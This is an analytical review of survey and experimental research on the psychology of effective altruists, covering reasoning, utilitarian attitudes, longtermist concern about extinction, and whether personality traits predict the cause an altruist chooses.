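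EAs with higher reasoning scores reported giving *less* of their income to charity (−0.31). Careless respondents could also explain this result, because someone who drags a 0–100% slider to a random position will usually report a very large donation. Law and colleagues instead suggest that reflective people may dwell on what else they could do with the money, or that reasoning mainly guides where people give, not how much.

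Some evidence doesn't fit the carelessness explanation. In the 2018 EA Survey, among people who gave, those higher in need for cognition also tended to donate slightly less, after controlling for age, sex and income. The questions about giving were also probably confusing even for careful people. EAs said that they spent 24% of their time volunteering, which is 41 hours a week if "time" means every hour of the week. The organ donors, whom Law and colleagues recruited through a research laboratory's network, said 22%.

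If careless respondents remained, then attentive EAs are further ahead of the public on reasoning than the table shows, and the careless responses may partly explain why no difference appeared in actively open-minded thinking. Law and colleagues have made the excluded responses public, so other researchers could check whether the odd correlations grow as the exclusion rules get looser.

### Two kinds of utilitarianism

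Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, with everyone's welfare counting equally. It requires more sacrifice for strangers than ordinary morality does, and it more readily permits harming some people to produce a greater benefit for others. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures agreement with the first idea on its impartial beneficence subscale and with the second on its instrumental harm subscale.

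A philosopher can derive both impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm from the same principle, but most people don't get their moral views from a principle. Suppose that, on scales from 1 to 7, Anna scores 6 for impartial beneficence and 2 for instrumental harm, while Ben scores 2 and 6. Both average 4, so they would get the same score on a single utilitarianism scale. But Anna would give up a great deal for strangers and refuse to hurt anyone, while Ben thinks hurting people can be justified and feels no duty to give up much himself.

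Law and colleagues found that organ donors resemble Anna. The donors scored above the public on impartial beneficence, and EAs scored highest of all. On instrumental harm, EAs scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the donors, so the donors scored about 0.2 below the public, a difference that could be due to chance. People can evidently give a kidney to a stranger without thinking it acceptable to sacrifice one person for several.

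The founding texts of effective altruism explicitly reject instrumental harm, yet EAs endorse it more than the public does. Effectiveness-focus might explain this, since it correlates at 0.34 with instrumental harm among Americans. EAs scored 1.06 standard deviations above the public on effectiveness-focus. If that were the only cause, they should score about 1.06 × 0.34 = 0.36 standard deviations above the public on instrumental harm. The actual gap was well over twice as large. Using the larger gap in effectiveness-focus from the survey of 226 EAs (about 1.6) raises the prediction only to 0.54.

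The rest of the gap may come partly from recruitment through Peter Singer's X account, since followers of a utilitarian philosopher may well be more utilitarian than the typical EA. But Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom found some evidence that Giving What We Can pledgers accept instrumental harm more than other people do. Reading and discussing utilitarian arguments may also lead some members to accept conclusions they would once have rejected. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations. It also measures only agreement with statements, not behavior.

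Much research on utilitarian thinking has tested only instrumental harm, which is the clearest practical reason to keep it separate from impartial beneficence. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Among the same Americans who completed the Oxford scale, willingness to push him correlated at 0.31 with effectiveness-focus and only 0.08 with expansive altruism. The correlations for instrumental harm were similar, whereas impartial beneficence correlated mainly with expansive altruism. So when researchers find that reflective people give more "utilitarian" answers to trolley problems, they learn something about who accepts harm but very little about who would donate to a stranger.

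The same limitation applies to research on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. One of them, openness, includes intellect, or curiosity about abstract ideas. In two studies, intellect was the strongest predictor of judging actions by their consequences, with the other traits held constant. Politeness predicted judging actions by rules. Participants in one study judged acts such as lying, breaking promises and malicious gossip, and those in the other judged dilemmas like the footbridge. The researchers cautioned that their findings do not extend to utilitarianism as a whole, since neither study measured impartial concern for others.

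Intellect may also explain why the 2018 EA Survey found such high need for cognition while openness did not stand out. The survey measured each Big Five trait with only two items, and those for openness were "open to new experiences, complex" and "conventional, uncreative." Someone who loves abstract argument but prefers a fixed routine might score in the middle on these items. Need for cognition is much closer to intellect than they are.

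EAs differ from the public in other moral views too, and organ donors again differ less. Law and colleagues asked how much moral concern people owe to different beings. Both EAs and organ donors showed more concern than the public for strangers, stigmatized people, members of other groups, and villains. But EAs showed less concern for friends and family than either donors or the public. They also placed less value than the public on authority, purity, reciprocity, heroism and property rights, while donors differed from the public only on purity. EAs seem to have a less conventional morality overall, as well as a wider circle of concern.

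Impartial beneficence does not reliably lead to action, even among EAs. It did not predict how often they allocated real money to the more effective cause or what share of their income they said they gave. Breadth of moral concern did predict how often they chose the more effective cause. Because participants weren't giving away their own money, the donation task measures their priorities better than their willingness to sacrifice.

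### Does reflection draw people in?

If reflective people are more likely to join effective altruism, reflection should predict how newcomers react to it. The evidence so far suggests that its effect on first impressions is small. Among the 96 New York University students who completed the EA scales, actively open-minded thinking correlated at only 0.10 with agreement with the ideas, 0.12 with interest in learning more and 0.03 with considering a 10% donation. Expansive altruism correlated at more than 0.4 with all three. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.10 has a confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.29, which is consistent with a modest effect but not a strong one.

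The small correlation (0.10) between actively open-minded thinking and agreement may arise mostly through effectiveness-focus. Students who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking also scored higher on effectiveness-focus (0.24) but not on expansive altruism (0.05). Effectiveness-focus correlated at 0.35 with agreement, so if open-mindedness affected agreement only through effectiveness-focus, the two would correlate at 0.24 × 0.35 = 0.08. Being willing to look for evidence against their views may make people readier to pass over a favorite charity for a better one, without making them want to give more.

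The scales' developers suggested that attitudes to evidence matter less when people first hear about effective altruism and more once they engage with harder questions, such as which problems to prioritize. Law and colleagues' regressions seem to fit this, because reasoning predicted effectiveness-focus strongly among EAs and hardly at all in the public. But careless respondents could produce the same contrast, so the regressions are only weak support.

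A weak correlation between actively open-minded thinking and initial agreement with effective altruist ideas may be enough to explain the data on open-mindedness. If people who join are about two standard deviations above average in agreement, and agreement correlates at 0.10 with actively open-minded thinking, then members should score about 0.2 standard deviations above the public on that trait, which is consistent with Law and colleagues' data. For the same process to produce a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in need for cognition or cognitive reflection, those traits would have to correlate at about 0.25 with agreement. The student survey did not include them, so this remains a guess.

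Reflection could also affect who stays involved after first liking the ideas. Suppose a student, Daniel, loves the idea of helping people as much as possible and goes to a meeting, where somebody recommends a long report comparing malaria nets with vitamin supplements. Daniel finds it dull and doesn't come back, while a friend who was less enthusiastic at first reads the whole thing and stays. Daniel would score higher than his friend in a survey of first reactions, but a survey of members would include only the friend. If this happened often, members would be more reflective than the public even if reflection had no effect on who liked the ideas at first and membership never changed how anyone thinks.

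In the Kagan and Fitz survey, people who scored higher on maximizing were more supportive in their first reactions to effective altruism. But Giving What We Can pledgers scored lower on maximizing than other people, which Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom had not expected. Effective altruists in the 2018 survey scored about average, at 3.47 compared with 3.52 in a sample of American adults.

Open-mindedness did predict one reaction among the New York University students, openness to changing career for greater impact. The correlation was 0.30, nearly as strong as the one for expansive altruism (0.33). Even with six reactions tested, a correlation this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though nobody has yet replicated it. People who think they should reconsider their beliefs may also be more willing to reconsider their plans, and changing plans is easier for a 20-year-old than for someone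 with a profession and a mortgage.

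## Does concern for the far future make people take extinction more seriously?

People are much more likely to judge extinction worse than any other catastrophe when prompted to think about the far future. Most don't think about it unprompted, and those who say they care about distant generations are only moderately more worried about extinction than everyone else. The evidence on prompting comes from experiments by Schubert and colleagues, which use Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone.

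In a world of 8 billion people, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% (the 0–80 gap) is 6.4 billion deaths. The difference between 80% and 100% dead (the 80–100 gap) is another 1.6 billion deaths, plus the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. People who count only the deaths should judge the 0–80 gap worse. People who value the lost future at more than 4.8 billion lives should judge the 80–100 gap worse, which counts as finding extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives is about two million times that threshold.

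The answer also depends on whether people expect the survivors of a catastrophe to recover. Suppose the future is worth *F* billion lives, and *p* is the chance that the survivors of an 80% catastrophe never recover. The 0–80 gap is then 6.4 + *pF*, and the 80–100 gap is 1.6 + (1 − *p*)*F*. The 80–100 gap is larger only if (1 − 2*p*)*F* is more than 4.8, which is impossible when *p* is a half or more, however large *F* is. So someone could care enormously about future people and still judge the 0–80 gap larger, because they expect that the survivors would never recover. Schubert and colleagues used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

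### What changes the answer

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people picture the victims of each catastrophe and forget what would come later. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The plain version described only the three outcomes. In another version the victims were zebras, for whom people presumably feel less. In a third, the catastrophe sterilized 80% or 100% of people instead of killing them. The reminder version asked participants to consider long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80% of people and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. The utopian version described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

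Schubert and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk is top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
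| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder doubled the share in both countries. Because participants were randomly assigned to read it, this is good evidence that thinking about the long-term future causes people to see extinction differently. But the reminder also told participants that recovery was possible, so it may have changed their estimate of *p* as well as drawing their attention to the future. It also made fairly clear what the researchers had in mind, and some participants may have gone along with it. About half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read the reminder still chose the 0–80 gap.

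The sterilization version had a weaker effect in the US, where the rise from 19% to 29% narrowly missed statistical significance. Sympathy for the victims seems to partly explain why people don't find extinction uniquely bad, though perhaps less so for Americans.

The utopian version raised the British share 26 points more than the reminder did, so people respond to how good the future would be as well as to whether there would be one. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), as did people who described themselves as optimists (0.32). This makes sense, because someone who cares about future people but expects them to lead miserable lives has less reason to mind if they never exist. Concern for the far future leads people to worry about extinction only if they also have some hope for that future.

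Only participants who gave the expected ranking went on to the question about gaps. This rule excluded a third of the Oxford students who read the plain version. Excluding people after random assignment can distort a comparison, because the groups may lose different kinds of people. The conclusions still hold when everyone who started is counted. On that basis, 19% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, 39% after the reminder and 67% in the utopian version.

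Among people whose top cause was existential risk, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, even without a prompt. The group is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 69% to 94%. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motivation for working to prevent extinction. That is plausible, but they recruited these people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where Parfit's argument is well known. Many of them may have come to this view after they joined.

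### Does reflection lead to the same answer?

People who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad in both countries, but the relationship is weak. The odds ratios are about 1.16 in Britain, once corrected, and 1.23 in the US. (The British odds ratio is not the paper's only slip. The test statistic printed for the British zebra version is identical to the American one and doesn't fit the British counts, so the counts are the safest guide.)

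If these ratios are for each correct answer on the original three-question test, then getting all three right instead of none multiplies the odds by 1.57 in Britain and 1.88 in the US. That would raise the chance of finding extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 32% in Britain and from 19% to 30% in the US. In that case, a short paragraph about the long-term future had a larger effect than the largest possible difference in test scores.

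Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad, while intuition leads them away from that view. But the result could also come from careful reading. The coefficients cover all five versions of the text, two of which point readers towards the gap between 80% and 100% of people dying. People who do well on trick questions probably also read instructions more carefully, so they would be more likely to notice the hint.

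### Measuring concern for distant generations

A reminder changes what people think about for a few minutes, but some people may care about the far future all the time. A group based mainly at Boston College has built questionnaires to find them. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-item scale of that name in six studies with 4,878 people. In later studies, participants answered each item separately for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now, on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers call people "longtermists" if they score at least 75 for the nearest generation and no lower for the more distant ones. About a quarter of Americans qualify, though very few of them belong to the longtermist movement.

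The group then developed a successor, the Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Inventory, in eight studies with 6,866 people. They based the first 20 statements on books by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, asked ChatGPT for more, and kept the seven that best measured a single trait. These include the claims that people today can steer the long-term future to a better course and that doing so is a key moral priority.

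In the first large test of these seven statements, participants rated them from 1 to 7 for several time frames in random order. People who started with generations 10,000 years away gave an average rating of 6.05, almost the same as the 6.10 from people who started with generations 100 years away. But when the people who had started at 100 years then rated generations 10,000 years away, their average was only 5.52. People seem to care less about far-future generations when they compare them with closer ones. The researchers find this ironic because effective altruists usually make their case by comparing near and distant beneficiaries, which may reduce concern for the distant ones.

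After that test, participants saw all the time frames at once, and average concern fell steadily with distance. The researchers define "impartial intergenerational beneficence" as high concern for every time frame. In the first two studies to use this classification, 23% of participants qualified by scoring above the sample's average for the nearest generation (about 79 out of 100) at every distance. Later studies required at least 75 at every distance. With the same four time frames, 23% again qualified. When the researchers added generations 100 and 500 years away, only 17% did, perhaps because these closer generations made the distant ones look less important. Roughly a fifth of Americans therefore qualify, but the exact share depends on which generations they are asked to compare.

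Neither questionnaire asks people to give anything up. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) acknowledge that fewer people might score highly on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale if its statements made trade-offs with present welfare explicit. They were responding to critics who say longtermists neglect people alive today. Across 4,032 participants, longtermists showed more moral regard than other people did for future generations, present-day outsiders and nature.

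One of the inventory studies did include a trade-off. Participants divided 100 points of moral concern among 12 kinds of recipient, two of which were future generations. People with equal concern for all future generations gave them 8.4 points, about twice as many as everyone else did (4.3). They gave 61 points to family, friends and others close to them, while everyone else gave 70. People with "equal concern for all future generations" therefore don't distinguish much between the year 3000 and the year 1,000,000, but they still care more about people close to them than about people in either year.

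### What goes with far-future concern?

The next table comes from a study of 542 Americans. The middle column gives each measure's correlation with the inventory score. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), between people who showed equal concern for all generations and the rest of the sample.

| Measure | Correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | 0.39 | 0.54 |
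| Wanting to leave a legacy | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Impartial beneficence | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Considering the future consequences of one's actions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Effectiveness-focus | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Feeling connected to one's future self | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Instrumental harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Effective altruism combines generosity with a focus on doing the most good, and concern for the far future correlates much more strongly with the generosity. The expansive altruism scale includes a statement about people thousands of years from now, which slightly inflates its correlation with far-future concern, but the impartial beneficence scale has no such statement and shows nearly the same pattern. The researchers predicted this. Caring about all generations does not commit anyone to choosing the option with the greatest benefit, let alone to harming people for it.

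The usual argument for prioritizing existential risk requires people both to care about those who might live in the future and to base decisions on very large numbers multiplied by small probabilities. A person who scores high on the inventory accepts the first part but may find the second absurd.

Legacy, the wish to leave a positive mark and be remembered well by later generations, predicted expansive altruism better than far-future concern did when the researchers put all the future-related measures into one regression (standardized coefficients of 0.36 and 0.25). It also predicted willingness to act, which they measured by adding up whether people would sign up for a longtermist newsletter, enter a draw for a free book, and commit 10% of their income. The coefficient was 0.20 for legacy and 0.08 for far-future concern, and the second was not statistically significant. In a larger replication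 with 1,535 people, the coefficients were 0.24 and 0.10, both statistically significant. Some of what looks like concern for future people may be a wish to matter to them.

The best evidence on behavior comes from a tedious task in which 1,197 participants could search pages of numbers for ones with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each completed page raised a few cents for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects to protect humanity's future. People with equal concern for all generations completed 3.25 pages on average and everyone else 2.08, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations. Concern accounted for about 4% of the variance in pages completed, which is small but typical for a questionnaire predicting a single act. Doing the task is better evidence than an intention to donate, though it took participants' time and none of their own pay.

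### Extinction threats, including AI

In the first inventory test, 903 people also answered questions about extinction. Far-future concern correlated at 0.35 to 0.39 with negative attitudes to human extinction, depending on the time frame. People with more far-future concern were also less likely to say that extinction would be acceptable because nothing matters or because humanity is doomed anyway. Some of this association comes from overlap between the measures. One of the attitude statements was that extinction would be bad because it would prevent future people from having positive lives, and anyone who cares about future people will tend to agree with that.

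Participants also rated their concern about six possible causes of extinction. The correlations with far-future concern were:

- 0.41 to 0.50 for climate change
- 0.25 to 0.28 for global pandemics
- 0.23 to 0.25 for nuclear war
- 0.11 to 0.17 for asteroid or meteor impacts
- 0.07 to 0.14 for volcanoes

The sixth threat was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The main text gives no correlation for it and refers readers to a supplementary table. In their discussion, the researchers say that people with more far-future concern worry more about threats "from climate change and pandemic disease to unaligned AI", so the association was presumably positive. Its size is hard to infer, because in a sample of 903 any correlation above about 0.07 is statistically significant, and the correlations for the other five threats vary widely.

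The correlations differ by a factor of about four. They should be similar if caring about future people made every extinction threat more worrying, since extinction by asteroid would end the human future as completely as extinction by climate change. One reason for the difference may be that the inventory is partly about what people can do, and people don't cause volcanoes. Another may be that its statement on extinction risk also mentions sustainable development goals, which will appeal most to people who already worry about the climate. Politics probably contributes too, since conservatives scored somewhat lower on far-future concern (correlations between −0.11 and −0.34), and Americans divide along party lines over climate change. None of these explanations gives a clear prediction for AGI, which people would cause but which has little to do with sustainability.

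These ratings also measure concern and not probability, so they don't show how likely people think any of the threats is.

### What are these people like?

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, gave personality questionnaires to 4,787 Americans and compared those who scored as longtermists on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale with everyone else. On the Big Five, longtermists were more agreeable (by 0.44 standard deviations), more open-minded (0.35) and more conscientious (0.25). They were no more extraverted and no more prone to negative emotions such as anxiety. On a different questionnaire, they also scored higher on honesty and humility (0.25) and slightly higher on extraversion and emotionality.

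Longtermists scored lower than other people on sadism, psychopathy and the willingness to manipulate others (Machiavellianism). The differences were about 0.2 standard deviations on a short questionnaire and up to about 0.6 on longer ones, where the largest was for manipulative tactics. Longtermists were about as likely as other people to believe that human nature is dishonest, but less willing to be dishonest themselves.

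The researchers had also predicted that longtermists would see the world as less safe, since concern for the future seems to imply an awareness of threats. The gap on this measure was only 0.10 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Longtermists did see the world as more meaningful (0.41), more interconnected (0.36) and more in need of their help (0.27).

This profile's stability depends on who counts as a longtermist. In a final study of 973 people, Syropoulos and colleagues identified longtermists in five ways: by their scores on the scale, by how they chose between sums of money for people alive now and people in the far future, by whether they placed future people inside their circle of moral concern, by whether they identified as longtermists after reading a short summary, and by whether they gave any of a $10 bonus to a longtermist charity. The figures after the share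 are gaps between the people each method identified and everyone else, and asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Method | Share who qualified | Sadism | Narcissism | Open-mindedness | "The world needs me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism Beliefs Scale | 24% | −0.28* | 0.03 | 0.31* | 0.43* |
| Money for present or future people | 11% | −0.25* | 0.13 | 0.34* | 0.33* |
| Circle of moral concern | 15% | −0.36* | −0.06 | 0.25* | 0.34* |
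| Identifies as a longtermist | 45% | −0.23* | 0.34* | 0.35* | 0.43* |
| Donates to the charity | 56% | −0.07 | 0.28* | 0.16* | 0.34* |
| All five | 2.5% | −0.89* | 0.01 | 0.73* | 0.94* |

The five methods overlap, since 25 people in the sample met all five criteria and only about one would have by chance if the methods were unrelated. But the methods don't just measure the same thing more or less strictly. If they did, all 106 people who passed the strictest one would have passed the rest, and only 25 did. "Concern for the far future" is evidently a family of related attitudes, so a study that measures one of them cannot assume its results apply to the others.

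Narcissism is associated with concern for the far future only where people can display that concern, by adopting a label or giving to a cause. Syropoulos and colleagues interpret this as a sign of virtue signaling, though they note that people who are confident they can change the distant future may naturally think highly of themselves. The 25 people who met every criterion were no more narcissistic than anyone else, but with such a small group, the estimated differences between them and others are uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

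These surveys can't show whether the concern comes from personality. Adult personality changes slowly, but Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that short lessons on longtermism increased both concern for future generations and action to protect them. Concern for the far future may therefore depend partly on what a person has recently read.

### Abstract thinking, or moral concern?

Another possible reason people differ has more to do with how they think than what they value. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. Things can be distant in time, in space, socially, or in how hypothetical they are. Someone planning a move next week thinks about boxes and parking, while someone planning a move in five years thinks about a fresh start. Human extinction is distant in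 nearly all of these ways, since the people it would prevent from existing are far off in time, strangers to everyone alive, and hypothetical.

The theory suggests two opposite predictions. People who habitually think abstractly may find it easier to regard humanity as a whole, with a past and a future, instead of picturing individual victims. They would then choose the 80–100 gap more often without caring more about future people than others do. The zebra and sterilization results fit this prediction, since both versions turn attention away from dying people and both raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But abstract victims arouse less feeling than vivid ones, so if concern for the far future depends on feeling, abstract thinking should weaken it.

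Neither Schubert and colleagues nor the Boston College group measured abstract thinking. The inventory's developers worried that their results might depend on asking only about extremely distant generations, which people would think of abstractly, so they added time frames of 100 and 500 years. The general pattern held. But the added time frames changed only how far away the future people were, so the results cannot separate participants' tendency to think abstractly from their moral concern. The Boston College group did measure consideration of future consequences and connection to one's future self, but these are about planning and identity rather than abstract thinking.

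The nearest evidence comes from a study of support for climate policy, not concern about extinction. In *Why Do Longtermists Care about Protecting the Environment?*, Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023) asked why longtermists among 784 Americans supported climate policies more than others did. Longtermists cared more about their legacy and felt closer to their future selves, but the explanations that held up best were their greater ability to imagine a better, greener future and their wider altruism. Imagining a society in which people live in harmony with nature is fairly concrete, even if the society is an ideal one, so the finding may hint that vividness helps more than abstraction does.

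People may also favor present-day causes because they prefer more certain outcomes, rather than because they care less about future people (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024). Someone who would gladly help people in the year 3000 may doubt that any help given now will reach them. That person would score low on any measure of willingness to give money or act, but their doubt might not affect their answer to Parfit's question, which stipulates what happens.

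A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Psychologists often induce abstract thinking by asking people repeatedly *why* they do something, and concrete thinking by asking *how*. Researchers could randomly assign people to one exercise or the other, then give them Parfit's question and the inventory. If the "why" group chose the 80–100 gap more often but showed no greater concern for future generations, abstract thinking would be affecting judgments of extinction by some means other than increasing that concern.

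## Do personality traits predict which cause an effective altruist chooses?

Broad personality traits barely predict which cause an effective altruist (EA) will choose. Moral attitudes and involvement in the movement predict it better. EAs who share the same principles still disagree about which causes those principles favor. Jamie E and David Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report that global poverty and AI risk received the highest ratings in the 2022 EA Survey, closely followed by biosecurity, which includes preventing engineered pandemics. One EA may buy malaria nets while another studies how AI could escape human control, and researchers have looked for personality differences that explain such choices.

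### The Big Five among effective altruists

The 2018 EA Survey also included a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. In 2024, AE Studio, an organization interested in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), gave a different Big Five questionnaire to about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers. The last three columns of the table show how each group compared with the general population.

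| Trait | High scorers are | 2018 average (1–7) | EAs, 2018 | EAs, 2024 | Alignment researchers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, creative | 5.48 | No clear difference | Higher | Higher |
| Conscientiousness | Organized, reliable | 4.95 | Higher among younger men and older women | Higher | Higher |
| Agreeableness | Warm, cooperative | 4.54 | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |
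| Extraversion | Outgoing, energetic | 3.74 | No clear difference | Higher | Higher |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | 3.12 | Lower among men | Higher | Higher |

The two sets of results conflict on agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism, most sharply on neuroticism. In 2018, male EAs aged 21 to 30 scored roughly 0.26 to 0.42 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than other men of that age. But Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that alignment researchers exceeded the public more on neuroticism than on any other trait. They suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what attracts people to AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 data.

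Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of comparison group. The 2018 analysts used norms for the same ten items, split by age and gender. AE Studio's team used the sample from the paper that validated their questionnaire. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, noticed that this sample seems to contain only Brazilians.

The questions about agreeableness also differ. The 2018 survey used two items, "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome", with the second scored in reverse, and many EAs agreed with both. The 2024 questionnaire had no reverse-scored agreeableness items, so someone kind but argumentative would look more agreeable on it. If EAs had taken "critical" as a compliment to their thinking, the item should have correlated with openness, but its correlation with each of the two openness items was −0.001.

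AE Studio wanted EAs who spend more than five hours a week on a cause, so its sample may also have been more committed. Moss checked this by looking at the roughly 250 respondents in 2018 who volunteered more than five hours a week. Their agreeableness was close to that of the other 2018 respondents, and they scored lower on neuroticism than the 2024 EAs. Commitment therefore doesn't seem to explain the conflict.

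### Fifty-five tests

*Correlations between cause prioritization and the big five personality traits* (Elizabeth E., 2020) used anonymized data from nearly 1,200 of the 2018 respondents, who had rated 11 causes on a five-step scale from "top priority" to "no resources". For each cause, the paper compared people who called it the top priority with people who would give it nothing, and left out everybody in between. It made this comparison on five traits for each cause, for a total of 55 tests.

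Ten of the 55 p-values were below 0.05, when chance alone should produce two or three. But none of the three predictions Elizabeth E. had written down beforehand held. Openness was not associated with prioritizing AI safety, conscientiousness with prioritizing animal welfare, or low emotional stability with prioritizing mental health.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is a standard way to decide which results to believe after many tests. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher keeps, here to 5%. It works as follows:

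1. Rank all 55 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold of its rank × 0.05 / 55. The smallest p-value must be at or below 0.0009, and the tenth smallest at or below 0.0091.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value meets its threshold, and keep that result and every result ranked before it.

Elizabeth E.'s text gives nine of the ten p-values. The tenth must be between 0.009 and 0.05, so it could move results with larger p-values down one rank, which would raise their thresholds slightly. The table uses the highest threshold each result could have.

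| Cause | Trait | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Conscientiousness | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Improving rationality | Openness | 0.017 | 0.0027 |
| Mental health | Conscientiousness | 0.018 | 0.0036 |
| Mental health | Agreeableness | 0.023 | 0.0045 |
| Animal welfare | Emotional stability | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| Improving rationality | Extraversion | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| Mental health | Extraversion | 0.028 | 0.0073 |
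| Nuclear security | Openness | 0.046 | 0.0082 |
| Improving rationality | Emotional stability | 0.048 | 0.0091 |

None of the ten results survives the correction. The climate change result has the smallest p-value, 0.009, but it is still above its threshold, since 0.0091 is the threshold for the tenth smallest. The remaining 45 p-values can't make any of the ten significant either, because they are all above 0.05 and no threshold is higher than that.

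One forum commenter defended the results by calculating that ten or more of 55 tests would come out significant by chance only 0.04% of the time. That calculation assumes the tests were independent, but they weren't, because the same people rated every cause and a person's traits correlate with each other. Ten is still a lot, so some of the differences may well be real, but the data can't show which. Anyone who accepts all ten should expect roughly a quarter of them to be false.

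Even a real difference between the groups may come from something other than personality. Women in the survey were much more supportive of climate change as a cause than men, and women also tend to score higher on conscientiousness. Conscientious people could therefore appear to favor climate work only because more of them are women. Moss raised this problem and also noted that people who give the most extreme ratings are a small and perhaps unusual part of the sample.

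### Using everyone's answers

Comparing the two ends of a scale discards most of the data. If 300 of 1,200 people call a cause the top priority and 30 would give it nothing, the test uses only 330 people, and its precision depends mostly on the 30. Moss recalled finding mostly null results for the Big Five when he used all the response categories, ordered from lowest to highest.

One reason could be the low reliability of scores based on two items. But a strong relationship would still be detectable in a sample this large. With 1,200 people, any correlation above about 0.06 is statistically significant before correction. If the trait scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the cause ratings 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a true one of about 0.10, which would explain 1% of the variance.

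The 2018 survey's analysts later scored each person by taking their average rating for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and subtracting their average rating for global poverty and mental health. No Big Five trait predicted this score once the analysts controlled for age and gender. People who said they try to see things from others' point of view leaned slightly towards the present-day causes. This weak correlation is consistent with the idea that concern for others depends on being able to picture them.

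EAs may also be too similar to each other for correlations to show up, as they probably are on need for cognition.

### Moral attitudes do better

The clearest difference between supporters of different causes appeared when Caviola and colleagues tested their two scales in a survey of 226 EAs. Of the respondents, 48% chose existential risk or longtermism as the most important cause and 34% chose global poverty. These two groups differed on both scales.

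| Scale | Longtermists | Poverty-focused | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Effectiveness-focus | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

These are large gaps for people who belong to the same movement. The first is partly circular, because one of the six expansive altruism items is about people thousands of years from now. If longtermists scored two points higher than the others on that item, their average would rise by 0.33, more than half of the 0.6 gap. To explain the whole gap, they would have to score 3.6 points higher on it, which seems too much on a seven-point scale.

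The gap on the effectiveness-focus scale is better evidence because none of that scale's items mention the future. It also fits the case for reducing extinction risk, which relies heavily on calculation.

Involvement in the movement could explain both gaps. The longtermists identified more strongly with effective altruism, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Since identification correlated at about 0.36 with each scale, that difference would produce a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations on each, well short of the actual gaps. But a single question about identification is a crude measure of involvement, and a better one might explain more.

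### Alignment researchers

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and ran a separate survey for EAs who do not work on technical alignment, which allows another comparison by cause. The EAs were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers. AE Studio reports only test statistics for these gaps, but with about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers, each gap is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Alignment researchers were slightly more open, but the difference was not statistically significant, so openness again did not distinguish people who choose AI safety.

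The alignment researchers were 84% men and mostly under 30, while the EAs were 60% men and mostly over 30. If women score half a standard deviation higher than men on agreeableness, the gender difference alone would produce a gap of 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 standard deviations, about a third of the observed gap. Age could account for some of the gap in conscientiousness, which tends to rise in early adulthood.

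The samples also differed in their moral values, which AE Studio measured with a questionnaire on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. People who score high on liberty value personal freedom, resist government control and defend people's right to personal wealth. Both samples scored low on traditionalism, but EAs scored higher on compassion and alignment researchers scored higher on liberty. About 80% of the EAs but only 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive, so politics probably explains some of the difference.

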